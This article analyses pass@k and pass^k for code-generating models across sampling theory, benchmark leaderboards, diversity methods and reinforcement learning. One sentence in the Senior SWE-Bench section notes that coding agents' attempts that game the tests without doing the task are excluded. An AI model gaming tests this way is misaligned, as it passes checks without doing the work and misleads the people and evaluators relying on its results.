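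| Samples | Chance of the correct program, ordinary sampling | Expected distinct programs, ordinary sampling | Chance of the correct program, without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1.6 | 29% |
| 3 | 27% | 1.9 | 71% |
| 4 | 34% | 2.2 | 100% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 | no programs left |
| 20 | 88% | 3.5 | no programs left |

The simplest way to get distinct programs is to draw normally and discard repeats. This wastes draws when a few programs are much more likely than the rest. In the example, collecting all four programs would take about 24 draws on average. *Incremental Sampling Without Replacement for Sequence Models* (Shi, Bieber and Sutton, 2020) avoids this waste by keeping a tree of the choices that led to each finished program. Each branch records how much probability remains for programs that begin that way. When the model finishes a program, the method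 subtracts that program's probability from every branch on its path, so later draws cannot produce it again.

They tested the method on the pseudocode translation tasks of Kulal and colleagues. On one test set, 47 samples without replacement solved as many tasks as 100 ordinary samples, and on the other it took 66. Each method used its own best temperature, 0.4 without replacement and 0.8 with it. A low temperature favors the model's more probable programs, which are often better, but it also makes ordinary sampling repeat them more. Sampling without replacement avoids those repeats. At 100 samples, it solved only 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points more tasks on the two test sets.

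The best order in which to try programs depends on how well the model's probabilities match the truth. In *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search*, Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues (2021) assume an exact match, so a program to which the model gives probability q is the right one with probability q. The fastest search then tries each program once, from most to least probable. For the four programs above, it would need 1.6 tries on average.

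Under the same assumption, ordinary sampling needs four tries on average. A program with probability q takes 1/q draws to appear on average and is the right one with probability q, so each program contributes one try to the average. The average therefore equals the number of possible programs, and it is infinite if there are infinitely many. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that the best sampler without memory draws each program with probability proportional to the square root of its original probability, which would need 3.3 tries on average in the example. This is equivalent to applying a temperature of 2 to whole programs instead of tokens.

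If the correct program is the one with probability 0.10, square-root sampling raises its chance per draw to 0.17 and pass@5 from 41% to 62%. If A were correct instead, A's chance per draw would fall from 0.60 to 0.43. Square-root sampling therefore helps only when the model's most likely programs are wrong.

When any of these methods compares programs as text, it can miss duplicates. If the model can write A with hundreds of different variable names, excluding one version leaves the others, so five distinct texts could still all make the same mistake. Excluding programs that behave the same requires running them, and by then the model has already used the computation to write them.

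### Candidates that depend on one another

Candidates from a single reply are not independent, since one misreading of the task can make all of them wrong. The correlation between two candidates' outcomes is one measure of this dependence. It is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if the candidates always pass or fail together.

The beta-binomial model is a simple way to calculate the effect. It assumes that each reply has its own hidden success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that the candidates in the reply then pass independently at that rate. The average success rate is p = α/(α + β) and the correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). As an illustration, p = 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 give α = 0.3 and β = 0.7. The probability that five candidates all fail is

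0.7/1 × 1.7/2 × 2.7/3 × 3.7/4 × 4.7/5 = 0.47

The five candidates' chances of failing, each given that all the earlier ones failed, are 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.925 and 0.94. They rise because each failure makes it more likely that the reply has a low success rate, and therefore that the next candidate will fail too. The chance of at least one success is 53%, compared with 83% for five independent candidates.

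The *effective number of candidates* is the number of independent candidates that would give the same chance of success as the k candidates. If p is the chance that a single candidate passes and P is the chance that at least one of the k passes, the effective number is ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − p), about 2.1 here. Five independent samples always count as five by this definition, even if some are identical, because they are compared with independent samples that can also repeat.

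*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses a different effective number, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation. This number measures how precisely the candidates estimate an average success rate. The next table compares the two effective numbers for five candidates with p = 0.3.

| Correlation | Chance of at least one success | Effective number, by chance of success | Effective number, by precision |
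|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The two numbers diverge as k grows. With a correlation of 0.5, the precision number can never exceed 2, but the chance that at least one candidate succeeds keeps rising slowly. With a hundred candidates that chance is 81%, about the same as with 4.6 independent ones.

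A correlation measured across a whole benchmark does not show that the candidates for each task depend on one another. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, explain that even independent answers are correlated across problems, because two answers to an easy problem are both likely to be right. Bay and Yearick found correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 in mathematics results with 10,000 independent samples per problem. They found a correlation of about 0.0007 within problems, using five separate runs of 256 attempts on each of 500 problems. The benchmark's measured pass@k already includes the effect of varying difficulty, so applying the correction for correlation would count that effect twice.

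When a model writes several programs in one reply, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a system that improves programs by asking a model for several different rewrites at once. Among 2,299 pairs of programs from the same reply, none were identical and 1.91% were nearly identical. They warn that programs with different code do not necessarily behave differently or succeed independently.

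Their results on one task, packing 26 circles into a square, show why a single success rate may not describe a reply. In 495 replies of seven programs each, the first program scored better than the one it was rewriting 9.1% of the time, and at least one of the seven did so 32.7% of the time. If the seven had succeeded independently at the first program's rate, at least one would have scored better 49% of the time. The first program was valid 14.5% of the time, and at least one of the seven was valid 91.1% of the time, well above the 67% that the same calculation gives. Later programs in a reply were more often valid than earlier ones, so the seven did not share one success rate.

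If k candidates each pass with probability p, the probability that at least one passes is between p and kp (or 1, if kp exceeds 1), however the candidates depend on one another. It is at the lower limit if they always pass or fail together, and at the upper limit if no two ever pass together. Dependence can therefore help. In the four-program example, two samples drawn without replacement have a 29% chance of including the correct program, about the same as 3.2 ordinary samples. The beta-binomial model cannot represent this case because it allows only correlations of zero or more.

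### What is lost when duplicates are removed

If reliable tests can check every candidate, a second copy of a program adds nothing. Without such tests, the number of copies is evidence about which program to choose. Suppose a model writes the correct program with probability 0.40 and each of six wrong ones with probability 0.10. A random sample is correct 40% of the time. Removing duplicates from a large set of samples leaves all seven distinct programs, but a random pick from those is correct only 14% of the time. In the earlier example, where the correct program is rare, removing duplicates instead raises the success of a random pick from 10% to 25%.

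A selector can avoid this loss by discarding duplicates but keeping count of them. "Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" found that it worked best to group programs that behave the same and take one from each group, starting with the largest. The paper suggests this works because correct programs tend to behave alike, while wrong ones can fail in many different ways.

Program counts are misleading when a model repeats the same mistake. In the four-program example, choosing the most common program would become more likely to select the incorrect program A as the number of samples grew, even as pass@k approached 100%.

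## Scores and rankings at different k in benchmark runs

Two models with the same pass@1 can in theory have very different pass@k scores, and this also happens in published benchmark runs. However, many of the resulting changes in rank are due to a difference of one or two tasks.

### Codex on HumanEval

In 2021 Chen and colleagues scored their Codex models on HumanEval at three values of k. They also scored GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and Tabnine, a commercial autocomplete tool.

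| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 42 million | 5.1% | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 4.8% | 7.5% | 16.3% |
| Tabnine | 2.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Codex, 12 million | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |

The model with 300 million parameters solved more problems with 100 samples than the largest model, which is 40 times its size, solved with one. The paper's abstract gives the largest model's score with 100 samples as 70.2%, but its results table gives 72.3%.

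The eight Codex models tested ranked in order of size at every k, with the largest first. Only models from different families changed places. Tabnine was ahead of the smallest Codex model at k = 1 and k = 10 but behind it at k = 100, and GPT-Neo overtook the 42-million-parameter Codex model by k = 100. Both gaps at k = 100 amount to fewer than two of the 164 problems.

Chen and colleagues chose the temperature separately for each k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, and they used these two settings to compare models of different sizes. For Codex-S, a version further trained on correct standalone functions, the best temperature was 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 100. Choosing the temperature this way shows the most that a model can achieve at each k. But a user runs the model at one temperature, so a pass@1 and a pass@100 reported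 together may not describe any single way of using it.

The researchers also tested what a user could get from 100 samples without the hidden tests. For each program, they averaged the log probabilities the model gave its tokens, then submitted the program with the highest average. With Codex-S, this solved 44.5% of HumanEval. A single sample solved 37.7%, and a perfect choice among the 100 would have solved 77.5%, so the method recovered about a sixth of the possible gain. Summing the log probabilities instead sometimes did slightly worse than a random pick. The sum falls with every token, so it favours short programs.

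A different selector did much better on APPS, a set of 5,000 test problems in the style of programming contests. Each problem description includes three example inputs with their correct outputs. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem, kept the ones that passed all three examples, and measured how often one of the remaining programs was correct.

| APPS problems | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | Pass@1000 | One program that passes the three examples |
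|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.1% | 20.2% | 25.0% | 22.8% |
| Interview | 0.1% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

On the introductory and competition problems, three examples were enough to pick a correct program from 1,000 samples per problem for most of the problems counted as solved under pass@1000. This worked because the problem descriptions included usable tests.

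### Hundreds of attempts at one repair

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problem reports from real software projects on GitHub. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 independent attempts to fix each problem. In each attempt, the model explored and edited the project's files over many steps. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% with one attempt.

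The 56% and 43% scores are not comparable because the 43% is pass@1, while the 56% counts a problem as solved if any of 250 changes passes the hidden tests. A maintainer with a new bug report usually has no such tests, and any weaker way of choosing among the changes would keep at most part of the gain.

The tests were also unreliable for 11.3% of the problems, where the same change could pass on one run and fail on the next. This favours a model with 250 attempts, because each one is another chance to pass by luck. Brown and colleagues removed the affected problems and got similar results.

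They then compared costs, using the same agent software for three models.

| Model | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Total cost for 300 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |

Many attempts with a smaller model do not always beat a few with a larger one. Brown and colleagues compared two Llama 3 models with the same amount of computation. On CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems, the model with 70 billion parameters almost always did better than the one with 8 billion, even though the smaller model could make more attempts. On three sets of mathematics problems, the smaller model always did better. More attempts also don't help a model that has practically no chance of success. All eight Pythia models, which were trained on less code, solved nothing on CodeContests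 in 10,000 attempts per problem, while Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

Within a model family, the curves of pass@k against the logarithm of k had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in the value of k at which they began to rise. Curves like these don't cross, which fits the Codex models keeping the same order on HumanEval as k changed.

Such large gains are no longer possible on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-problem subset that people checked by hand. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, listed a top score of 97.0%, from Claude Opus 5. Further attempts could add at most three points to that score. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

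### SWE-rebench in February 2026

SWE-rebench avoids old problems by collecting new ones from GitHub. Its maintainers run every model five times on each problem, using the same simple agent and instructions. They publish pass@5 and the resolved rate averaged over the five runs. The February 2026 results cover 57 problems, 30 models and four coding products, such as Claude Code. The table below shows eight of the models, with their ranks among all 34 entries.

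| Model | Resolved rate | Rank | Pass@5 | Rank | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | 1 | 70.2% | 8 (tied) | $1.12 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 64.4% | 2 | 73.7% | 2 (tied) | $0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3% | 7 | 75.4% | 1 | $0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.9% | 8 | 73.7% | 2 (tied) | $0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 9 | 70.2% | 8 (tied) | $1.02 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 59.6% | 12 | 71.9% | 4 (tied) | $0.14 |
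| GPT-5.3-Codex | 58.2% | 19 | 62.5% | 27 | $0.40 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 38.9% | 31 | 63.2% | 23 (tied) | $0.13 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from seventh on resolved rate to first on pass@5, while Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first to a seven-way tie for eighth. Devstral Small 2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, gains the most. A single run solved about 22 problems on average, but the five runs together solved 36, which put it ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex.

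With 57 problems, each one is worth about 1.75 percentage points. On pass@5, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 43 problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 40 and Devstral Small 2 solved 36. GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 62.5% doesn't match any whole number of problems out of 57, but it does match 35 out of 56, so one of its problems probably went unscored. If so, it solved one fewer problem than Devstral Small 2. The scores are also noisy, because five runs are the minimum for estimating pass@5. The published margins of error cover the resolved rate but not pass@5.

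The maintainers also counted the problems that each of three models solved in all five runs. Subtracting this count from the number solved at least once gives the number of problems a model solved in some runs but not all.

| Model | Solved in all five runs | Solved in one to four runs | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 | 6 | 17 |
| GLM-5 | 30 | 10 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24 | 18 | 15 |

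DeepSeek-V3.2 solved two more problems than Claude Opus 4.6 when counting those solved in at least one run, but ten fewer when counting only those solved in every run. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only six problems in some runs but not others, so extra runs add little to its pass@k. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same pass@5, so their resolved rates differ only because one solves problems more consistently.

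Rankings by pass@5 also changed a lot from month to month. In January 2026 Claude Code had the highest pass@5, and the open model Qwen3-Coder-Next was in the top two. In February Claude Code tied for 16th and Qwen3-Coder-Next tied for 23rd. The two months are not directly comparable, because the February problems were new and the maintainers had added models, removed a limit of 80 steps per run, and removed a worked example from the instructions. Still, a buyer who chose a model by its January pass@5 would have had little reason to expect the same result in February.

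SWE-rebench has since moved to larger batches. According to AI Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, an update covering March, April and part of May 2026 added 110 Python tasks. One task in a batch of that size is worth 0.9 points instead of 1.75.

### What five cheap runs buy

In February, one run of Step-3.5-Flash cost $0.14 per problem, so five runs cost $0.70, compared with $1.12 for one run of Claude Opus 4.6. The five runs solved 41 of the 57 problems at least once, while one run of Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 37 on average. Five runs of Kimi K2.5 cost $1.05 per problem and solved 40 at least once.

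Step-3.5-Flash reaches 71.9% over five runs only if a selector picks a correct run whenever there is one. Picking one of the five at random would give a correct change 59.6% of the time, the same as a single run, at five times the cost. To match Claude Opus 4.6's 65.3%, the selector would have to recover 5.7 of the 12.3 points between random and perfect selection, a little under half.

Running the cheap model five times saves $0.42 per problem. At $60 an hour, that pays for 25 seconds of a programmer's time, which is not enough to read five changes to an unfamiliar project and choose the right one. If the project already has tests that would expose a wrong repair, running them costs very little and the cheap model is the better buy. The same applies to DeepSeek's five attempts in 2024, which looked even cheaper next to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

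### Three attempts on harder tasks

Several newer benchmarks for coding agents publish scores for three attempts. Snorkel's Senior SWE-Bench has a basic measure of success, which requires a change to pass tests of its behaviour, and a "tasteful" one, which also requires good code, as judged by a panel of two language models. Ehrenberg (2026) reported in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* that in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place with a tasteful pass@1 of 34.7%. Pass@3 broke the tie in favour of Claude Fable 5, which also had the highest pass^3.

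Each of the three models solved 33 of 95 tasks. All three solved 13 tasks, exactly two solved 18, and only one solved 24. One attempt from each model therefore solved 55 tasks (58%), compared with 35% for one attempt from any single model. GPT-5.6 Sol's output cost $0.99 per task and Claude Fable 5's cost $2.98, so three attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol cost about as much as one by Claude Fable 5.

Extra attempts also let the benchmark keep more of its tasks. Ehrenberg excludes attempts that game the tests without doing the task, and drops a task if this leaves a top model without a valid result. Three attempts give each model more chances at a valid result, and the number of dropped tasks fell from 12 to 5 out of 100.

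*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested each agent three times on each of 284 tasks, which involve answering questions about a codebase, writing tests and reorganising code.

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 34.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% |
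| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 25.2% | 13.9% |

The two leading agents tie on pass^3. Claude Opus 4.6 is about 3 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on pass@1, which is within the margins of error, but more than 8 points ahead on pass^3. Across the agents, Raghavendra and colleagues found that pass@3 was two to three times as high as pass^3. Even so, most of the agents' successes were on tasks they could solve repeatedly. If GPT-5.4 had a 43.5% chance of solving each task, its pass^3 would have been only 8%.

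The third benchmark comes from *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). It has 105 tasks in which agents edit code and also operate the running program through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Three models made three attempts at each task. The table shows results for the two groups of tasks with detailed data, 36 on websites and 29 on games.

| Tasks | Model | First attempt | Average of three attempts | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
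|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% | 67.6% | 75.0% | 61.1% |
| Web | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.3% | 52.8% | 58.3% | 44.4% |
| Web | Claude Fable 5 | 47.2% | 52.8% | 61.1% | 41.7% |
| Game | GPT-6 Astra | 37.9% | 50.6% | 62.1% | 34.5% |
| Game | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.3% | 20.7% | 31.0% | 3.4% |
| Game | Claude Fable 5 | 17.2% | 27.6% | 41.4% | 13.8% |

Wang and colleagues report the result of the first attempt as pass@1. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Fable 5 by 11 points on the web tasks, but it trails by one task at pass@3. Both models average 52.8% over three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's first attempt was unusually good. It solved 21 tasks, and the next two attempts solved no additional ones. Measuring pass@1 with a single run can therefore make the ranking appear to reverse between pass@1 and pass@3.

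On the game tasks, using only the first attempt as pass@1 also makes the benefit of retrying look too large. GPT-6 Astra gains 24 points between its first attempt and pass@3, but only 11.5 points if pass@1 is the average of all three attempts. All three models did much worse on the first attempt than on later ones. In 24 cases, a model solved a game task once or twice in three attempts. If the attempts were alike, the first should have succeeded in about 14 of these cases, but it succeeded in only 4. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, so something probably differed between the first attempts and the later ones, even though every attempt started from a fresh workspace with the same settings. The game results are therefore weak evidence about the benefit of independent retries.

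GPT-6 Astra ranked first at both pass@1 and pass@3 in all four groups of tasks. On the web tasks, its pass@3 lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was 16.7 points, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 30.6 points when Wang and colleagues resampled individual tasks. When they resampled whole families of related tasks, the interval widened to −6.7 to 42.9, which includes zero, so the lead is uncertain.

### When pass@N is reported as pass@1

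The SWE-rebench maintainers warn that teams that evaluate their own systems may report pass@N as pass@1. This happens if a team runs an agent N times on each task, uses the hidden tests to find a successful run, and publishes the result as if the agent had tried once. The mistake can be accidental, for example if a script retries a task until the tests pass.

The data in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) can be used to estimate how much such a score would gain. The researchers ran each combination of three models, two agent programs and two temperatures ten times on SWE-bench Verified, making 60,000 attempts in total. In one of the agent programs, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for software repair, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Mislabelling its pass@5 as pass@1 would therefore have added 18.5 points. For the stronger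 Devstral 2, it would have added 12.7 points, raising the score from 63.5% to 76.2%.

Reporting the best of several complete runs, which the SWE-rebench maintainers also warn against, is a smaller error because it picks one run for the whole benchmark instead of the best run for each task. In one of the agent programs, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% over ten runs, and its best run scored 26.4%. Across all the setups, the gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. This variation can produce a false improvement of 2 or 3 points, the size that many papers report. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score in the other agent program from 31.4% to 20.4%, so for this model a low temperature was worse even at k = 1, unlike for Codex on HumanEval.

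A system can legitimately make many attempts at a problem if it chooses a single one to submit without using the hidden tests. The result is a valid pass@1 for the whole system, but it doesn't show how well the underlying model does in one attempt, and it costs several times as much as a single attempt. The agent program also affects the score. Devstral 2 scored 63.5% in one agent program and 34.9% in the other, a bigger difference than five attempts made. SWE-rebench deals with both problems by running every model itself in the same agent. The SWE-bench leaderboard marks the runs that its own team performed or directly checked, and its default view of the Verified problems compares all models in one simple agent.

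### Does pass@k flatter unreliable agents?

Brooker objected in January 2026 that pass@k is "exponentially forgiving", because almost any agent looks good once k is large enough, and k often doesn't have to be very large. He argues that users are much less forgiving, since someone who tries an agent ten times and succeeds once concludes that it is bad. Many jobs also have several steps that must all succeed, and for those he prefers pass^k. He would use pass@k rarely and justify it each time.

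A modest k can lift an unreliable model above a more reliable one, but it doesn't make every model look good. Devstral Small 2 failed in 61% of its runs in February but still ranked above GPT-5.3-Codex on pass@5, although a user who asked each model once would have done much better with GPT-5.3-Codex. However, the Pythia models still scored zero after 10,000 attempts, Codex solved only 3.2% of the APPS competition problems with 1,000 attempts, and five runs added only 4.3 points to GPT-5.3-Codex's score.

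Anthropic's guide, from the same month, does not mention Brooker but takes a different position, that both measures are useful and the choice depends on the product. Pass^k matters most for agents that deal with customers. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time. According to the guide, pass@k is near 100% and pass^k near 0% by k = 10. This is true of a single task with a middling success rate, but a benchmark average changes much less as k grows. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60% of the SWE-rebench problems in all five runs. If it had had a 65.3% chance on every problem, it would have solved only 12% of them in all five.

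Anthropic also describes using pass@k to find broken tasks, which Brooker does not discuss. If a leading model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the task is probably broken, for example because its tests require something that the description never mentions. A single failed attempt cannot show this, because one failure is also expected on a task that is merely hard.

Brooker also allows exceptions, so the two positions differ mainly over who has to justify the choice. Brooker's stricter rule seems right for repairs to real software. A developer with a new bug doesn't have the hidden tests that decide a benchmark's pass@k, so a team that publishes the score should also name the selector that could achieve it.

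## Experiments that make the candidates less alike

The benchmark runs above used each model's candidates as generated. Researchers have tried to make the candidates differ more by rewording the request, raising the temperature, having the model plan before it writes code, or training it differently. More variety should raise pass@k, but it can lower pass@1.

### Ten solutions in one reply

Blyth, Wagner and Treude (2024), in *Creative and Correct*, compared three ways of getting ten solutions to each HumanEval problem, mostly from GPT-3.5. They started a new conversation for every solution, asked for ten different solutions in one reply, or asked for three at a time until they had ten. Some runs also used a frequency penalty, which makes a token less likely each time it appears, or discouraged tokens that were common in earlier batches. They measured variety by the share of solution pairs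 that a copied-code detector flagged as near-copies.

Asking for all ten solutions at once with the strongest frequency penalty produced the most variety, with only 4% of pairs near-copies, but just 11% of the solutions were correct. Programs have to repeat names, brackets and keywords, so a strong penalty on repetition probably breaks them. When the model was asked for three solutions at a time while discouraging tokens already used, 69% of solutions were correct and 20% of pairs were near-copies. Raising the temperature consistently increased variety and lowered correctness.

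Neither starting afresh for each solution nor asking GPT-3.5 for ten in one reply with default settings was among the best trade-offs, because for each method at least one other setting did as well or better on both correctness and variety. One of the best settings used GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show whether ten separate requests to the same model work better than one request for ten.

Blyth and colleagues reported almost only pass@1, because no setting reliably returned ten solutions. Their results therefore show how much variety lowers each candidate's chance of passing, but not whether it makes it more likely that at least one of ten candidates will pass. They also ran each setting only once. When a solution contained several functions, they tested them in turn until one passed, which may have raised the scores.

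### Temperature and wording

In *Piloting Copilot and Codex*, Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues (2022) sampled 100 programs per HumanEval problem from a later Codex model, at six temperatures and with 18 changes to the prompt. One change added the word "Complexity:" to the end of the problem description, so that the model completed that comment before it wrote code. The table shows the results for this prompt at the temperatures with published figures.

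| Temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.7% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| 0.2 | 50.0% | 72.5% | 86.0% |
| 0.4 | 46.5% | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| 0.6 | 43.0% | 81.9% | 97.0% |
| 1.0 | 22.9% | 70.7% | 96.3% |

At temperature 0, a hundred samples solved barely more problems than one, since nearly all of them were the same program. Raising the temperature to 0.6 lowered pass@1 by about 10 points and raised pass@100 by 41. Going from 0.6 to 1.0, the model's default, nearly halved pass@1 and improved none of the scores. The best temperature rose with k, as it had for the original Codex, but past a certain point raising it further lowered every score.

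Most changes to the wording lowered accuracy. Translating the descriptions into French reduced pass@10 from 71.7% to 58.6% at the default temperature. Ten of the 18 changes made GitHub Copilot significantly worse when it had one attempt per problem.

Different problems did best with different wordings, and the paper's abstract reports a one-attempt success rate of up to 79.27% on that basis. Döderlein and colleagues got such figures by choosing the best settings for each problem after seeing the test results. This is effectively pass@k, with wordings in place of samples. At temperature 0, choosing the best wording for each problem gave a pass@1 of 75.0%. Ten ordinary samples of the "Complexity:" prompt at temperature 0.6 did better, at 81.9%.

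### Searching over plans

Higher temperatures mostly change details of the code, and the model may still misunderstand the problem in the same way every time. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) tested whether the idea behind a program matters more than the code. They had GPT-4o-mini write five short solution sketches for each of 75 programming-contest problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. Programs from the same sketch tended to nearly all pass or nearly all fail, so sampling more programs from a bad sketch rarely helps.

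Their method, PlanSearch, varies the ideas systematically:

1. The model writes three to six observations about the problem, such as a useful property of the input.
2. The software forms every combination of at most two observations, including the empty one. Four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 combinations.
3. For each combination, the model derives further observations, and the software combines these in the same way.
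4. The model turns each resulting combination into a solution in plain language. It then writes a second solution after being told to suppose that the first is wrong.
5. The model translates each solution into pseudocode and then into Python.

This usually produces 300 to 400 programs per problem. A simpler method, IdeaSearch, has the model write one plain-language solution and then implement it in a separate request. The table gives results on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems.

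| Model | Pass@1, plain sampling | Pass@200, plain sampling | Pass@200, IdeaSearch | Pass@200, PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

The paper's headline comparison, 77.0% with PlanSearch against 60.6% with plain sampling, uses scores from different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 21.4 points over its own plain sampling, and GPT-4o gained 12.4. o1-mini, which already reasons at length before answering, gained only 0.5. Current leading models also reason this way, so they may gain less from PlanSearch than the models of 2024 did.

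PlanSearch often lowered pass@1, especially for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ended with the highest pass@200 of the four models that don't reason at length. Spreading the attempts over many ideas makes each idea less likely, including the right one. Each program also takes more compute to produce, although Wang and colleagues found that PlanSearch still scored higher for the same compute once the compute budget was large enough. Its programs are not independent because they share observations, so its pass@200 describes 200 programs picked from one pool, not 200 fresh attempts.

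To measure the variety of ideas, they had GPT-4o-mini judge whether two programs for the same problem used a similar idea. The diversity score is the share of pairs it judged dissimilar. Across models and methods, a higher score went with a larger relative improvement from pass@1 to pass@200. This supports their explanation, but part of the correlation may be automatic, because variety tends to lower pass@1, and a lower pass@1 makes the relative gain larger for the same pass@200.

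They also compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's instruction-trained version had a much higher pass@1 than its base model, but the base model overtook it as k grew. The same happened with many, but not all, of the other models and benchmarks.

### Why training on correctness narrows the candidates

Developers now train coding models by reinforcement learning on test results. For each training task, the model writes several programs, and each one scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely.

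Rewarding correct programs during training favours whichever one the model already writes most often. Suppose a model writes correct program X with probability 0.20, a different correct program Y with probability 0.05, and a wrong program otherwise. X appears four times as often as Y, so it receives four times as much reinforcement and becomes even more frequent. In a simple model where each program has its own adjustable score, X makes up about 97% of samples and Y about 2% by the time 99% of samples are correct. The reward depends only on the total share of correct programs, so nothing in the training stops X from displacing Y.

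Losing Y does no harm on this task because X passes nearly every time. It can matter on other tasks where only Y's approach works, if the model carries over its preference for X's approach.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for such a loss by comparing models before and after this kind of training. On mathematics benchmarks, the trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models overtook them at larger k. The original version of a 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at k = 128 on one benchmark. In a training run of their own, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

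They found the same pattern in programming. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M with a version trained on 12,000 contest-style problems, and DeepCoder-14B with the model it came from. Both starting models had already learned to follow instructions, so the comparisons isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Their breakdown of success rates on one mathematics benchmark shows how both results can hold. After training, more problems had success rates near 1 and more had rates of 0, while fewer had low rates in between. This shift toward the all-or-nothing pattern raises pass@1, so the trained model is still better for a user who asks for one program, but it lowers pass@k. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the original's recovered only part of the loss in pass@k.

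### Can training teach a model to solve new tasks?

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) later supported this with 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples, although a single sample succeeded only 23.5% of the time. The paper also found that longer training can add modest new ability.

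The curves do not always cross. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the curves for a 7-billion-parameter model crossed on a mathematics contest, while a 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its untrained version at every k.

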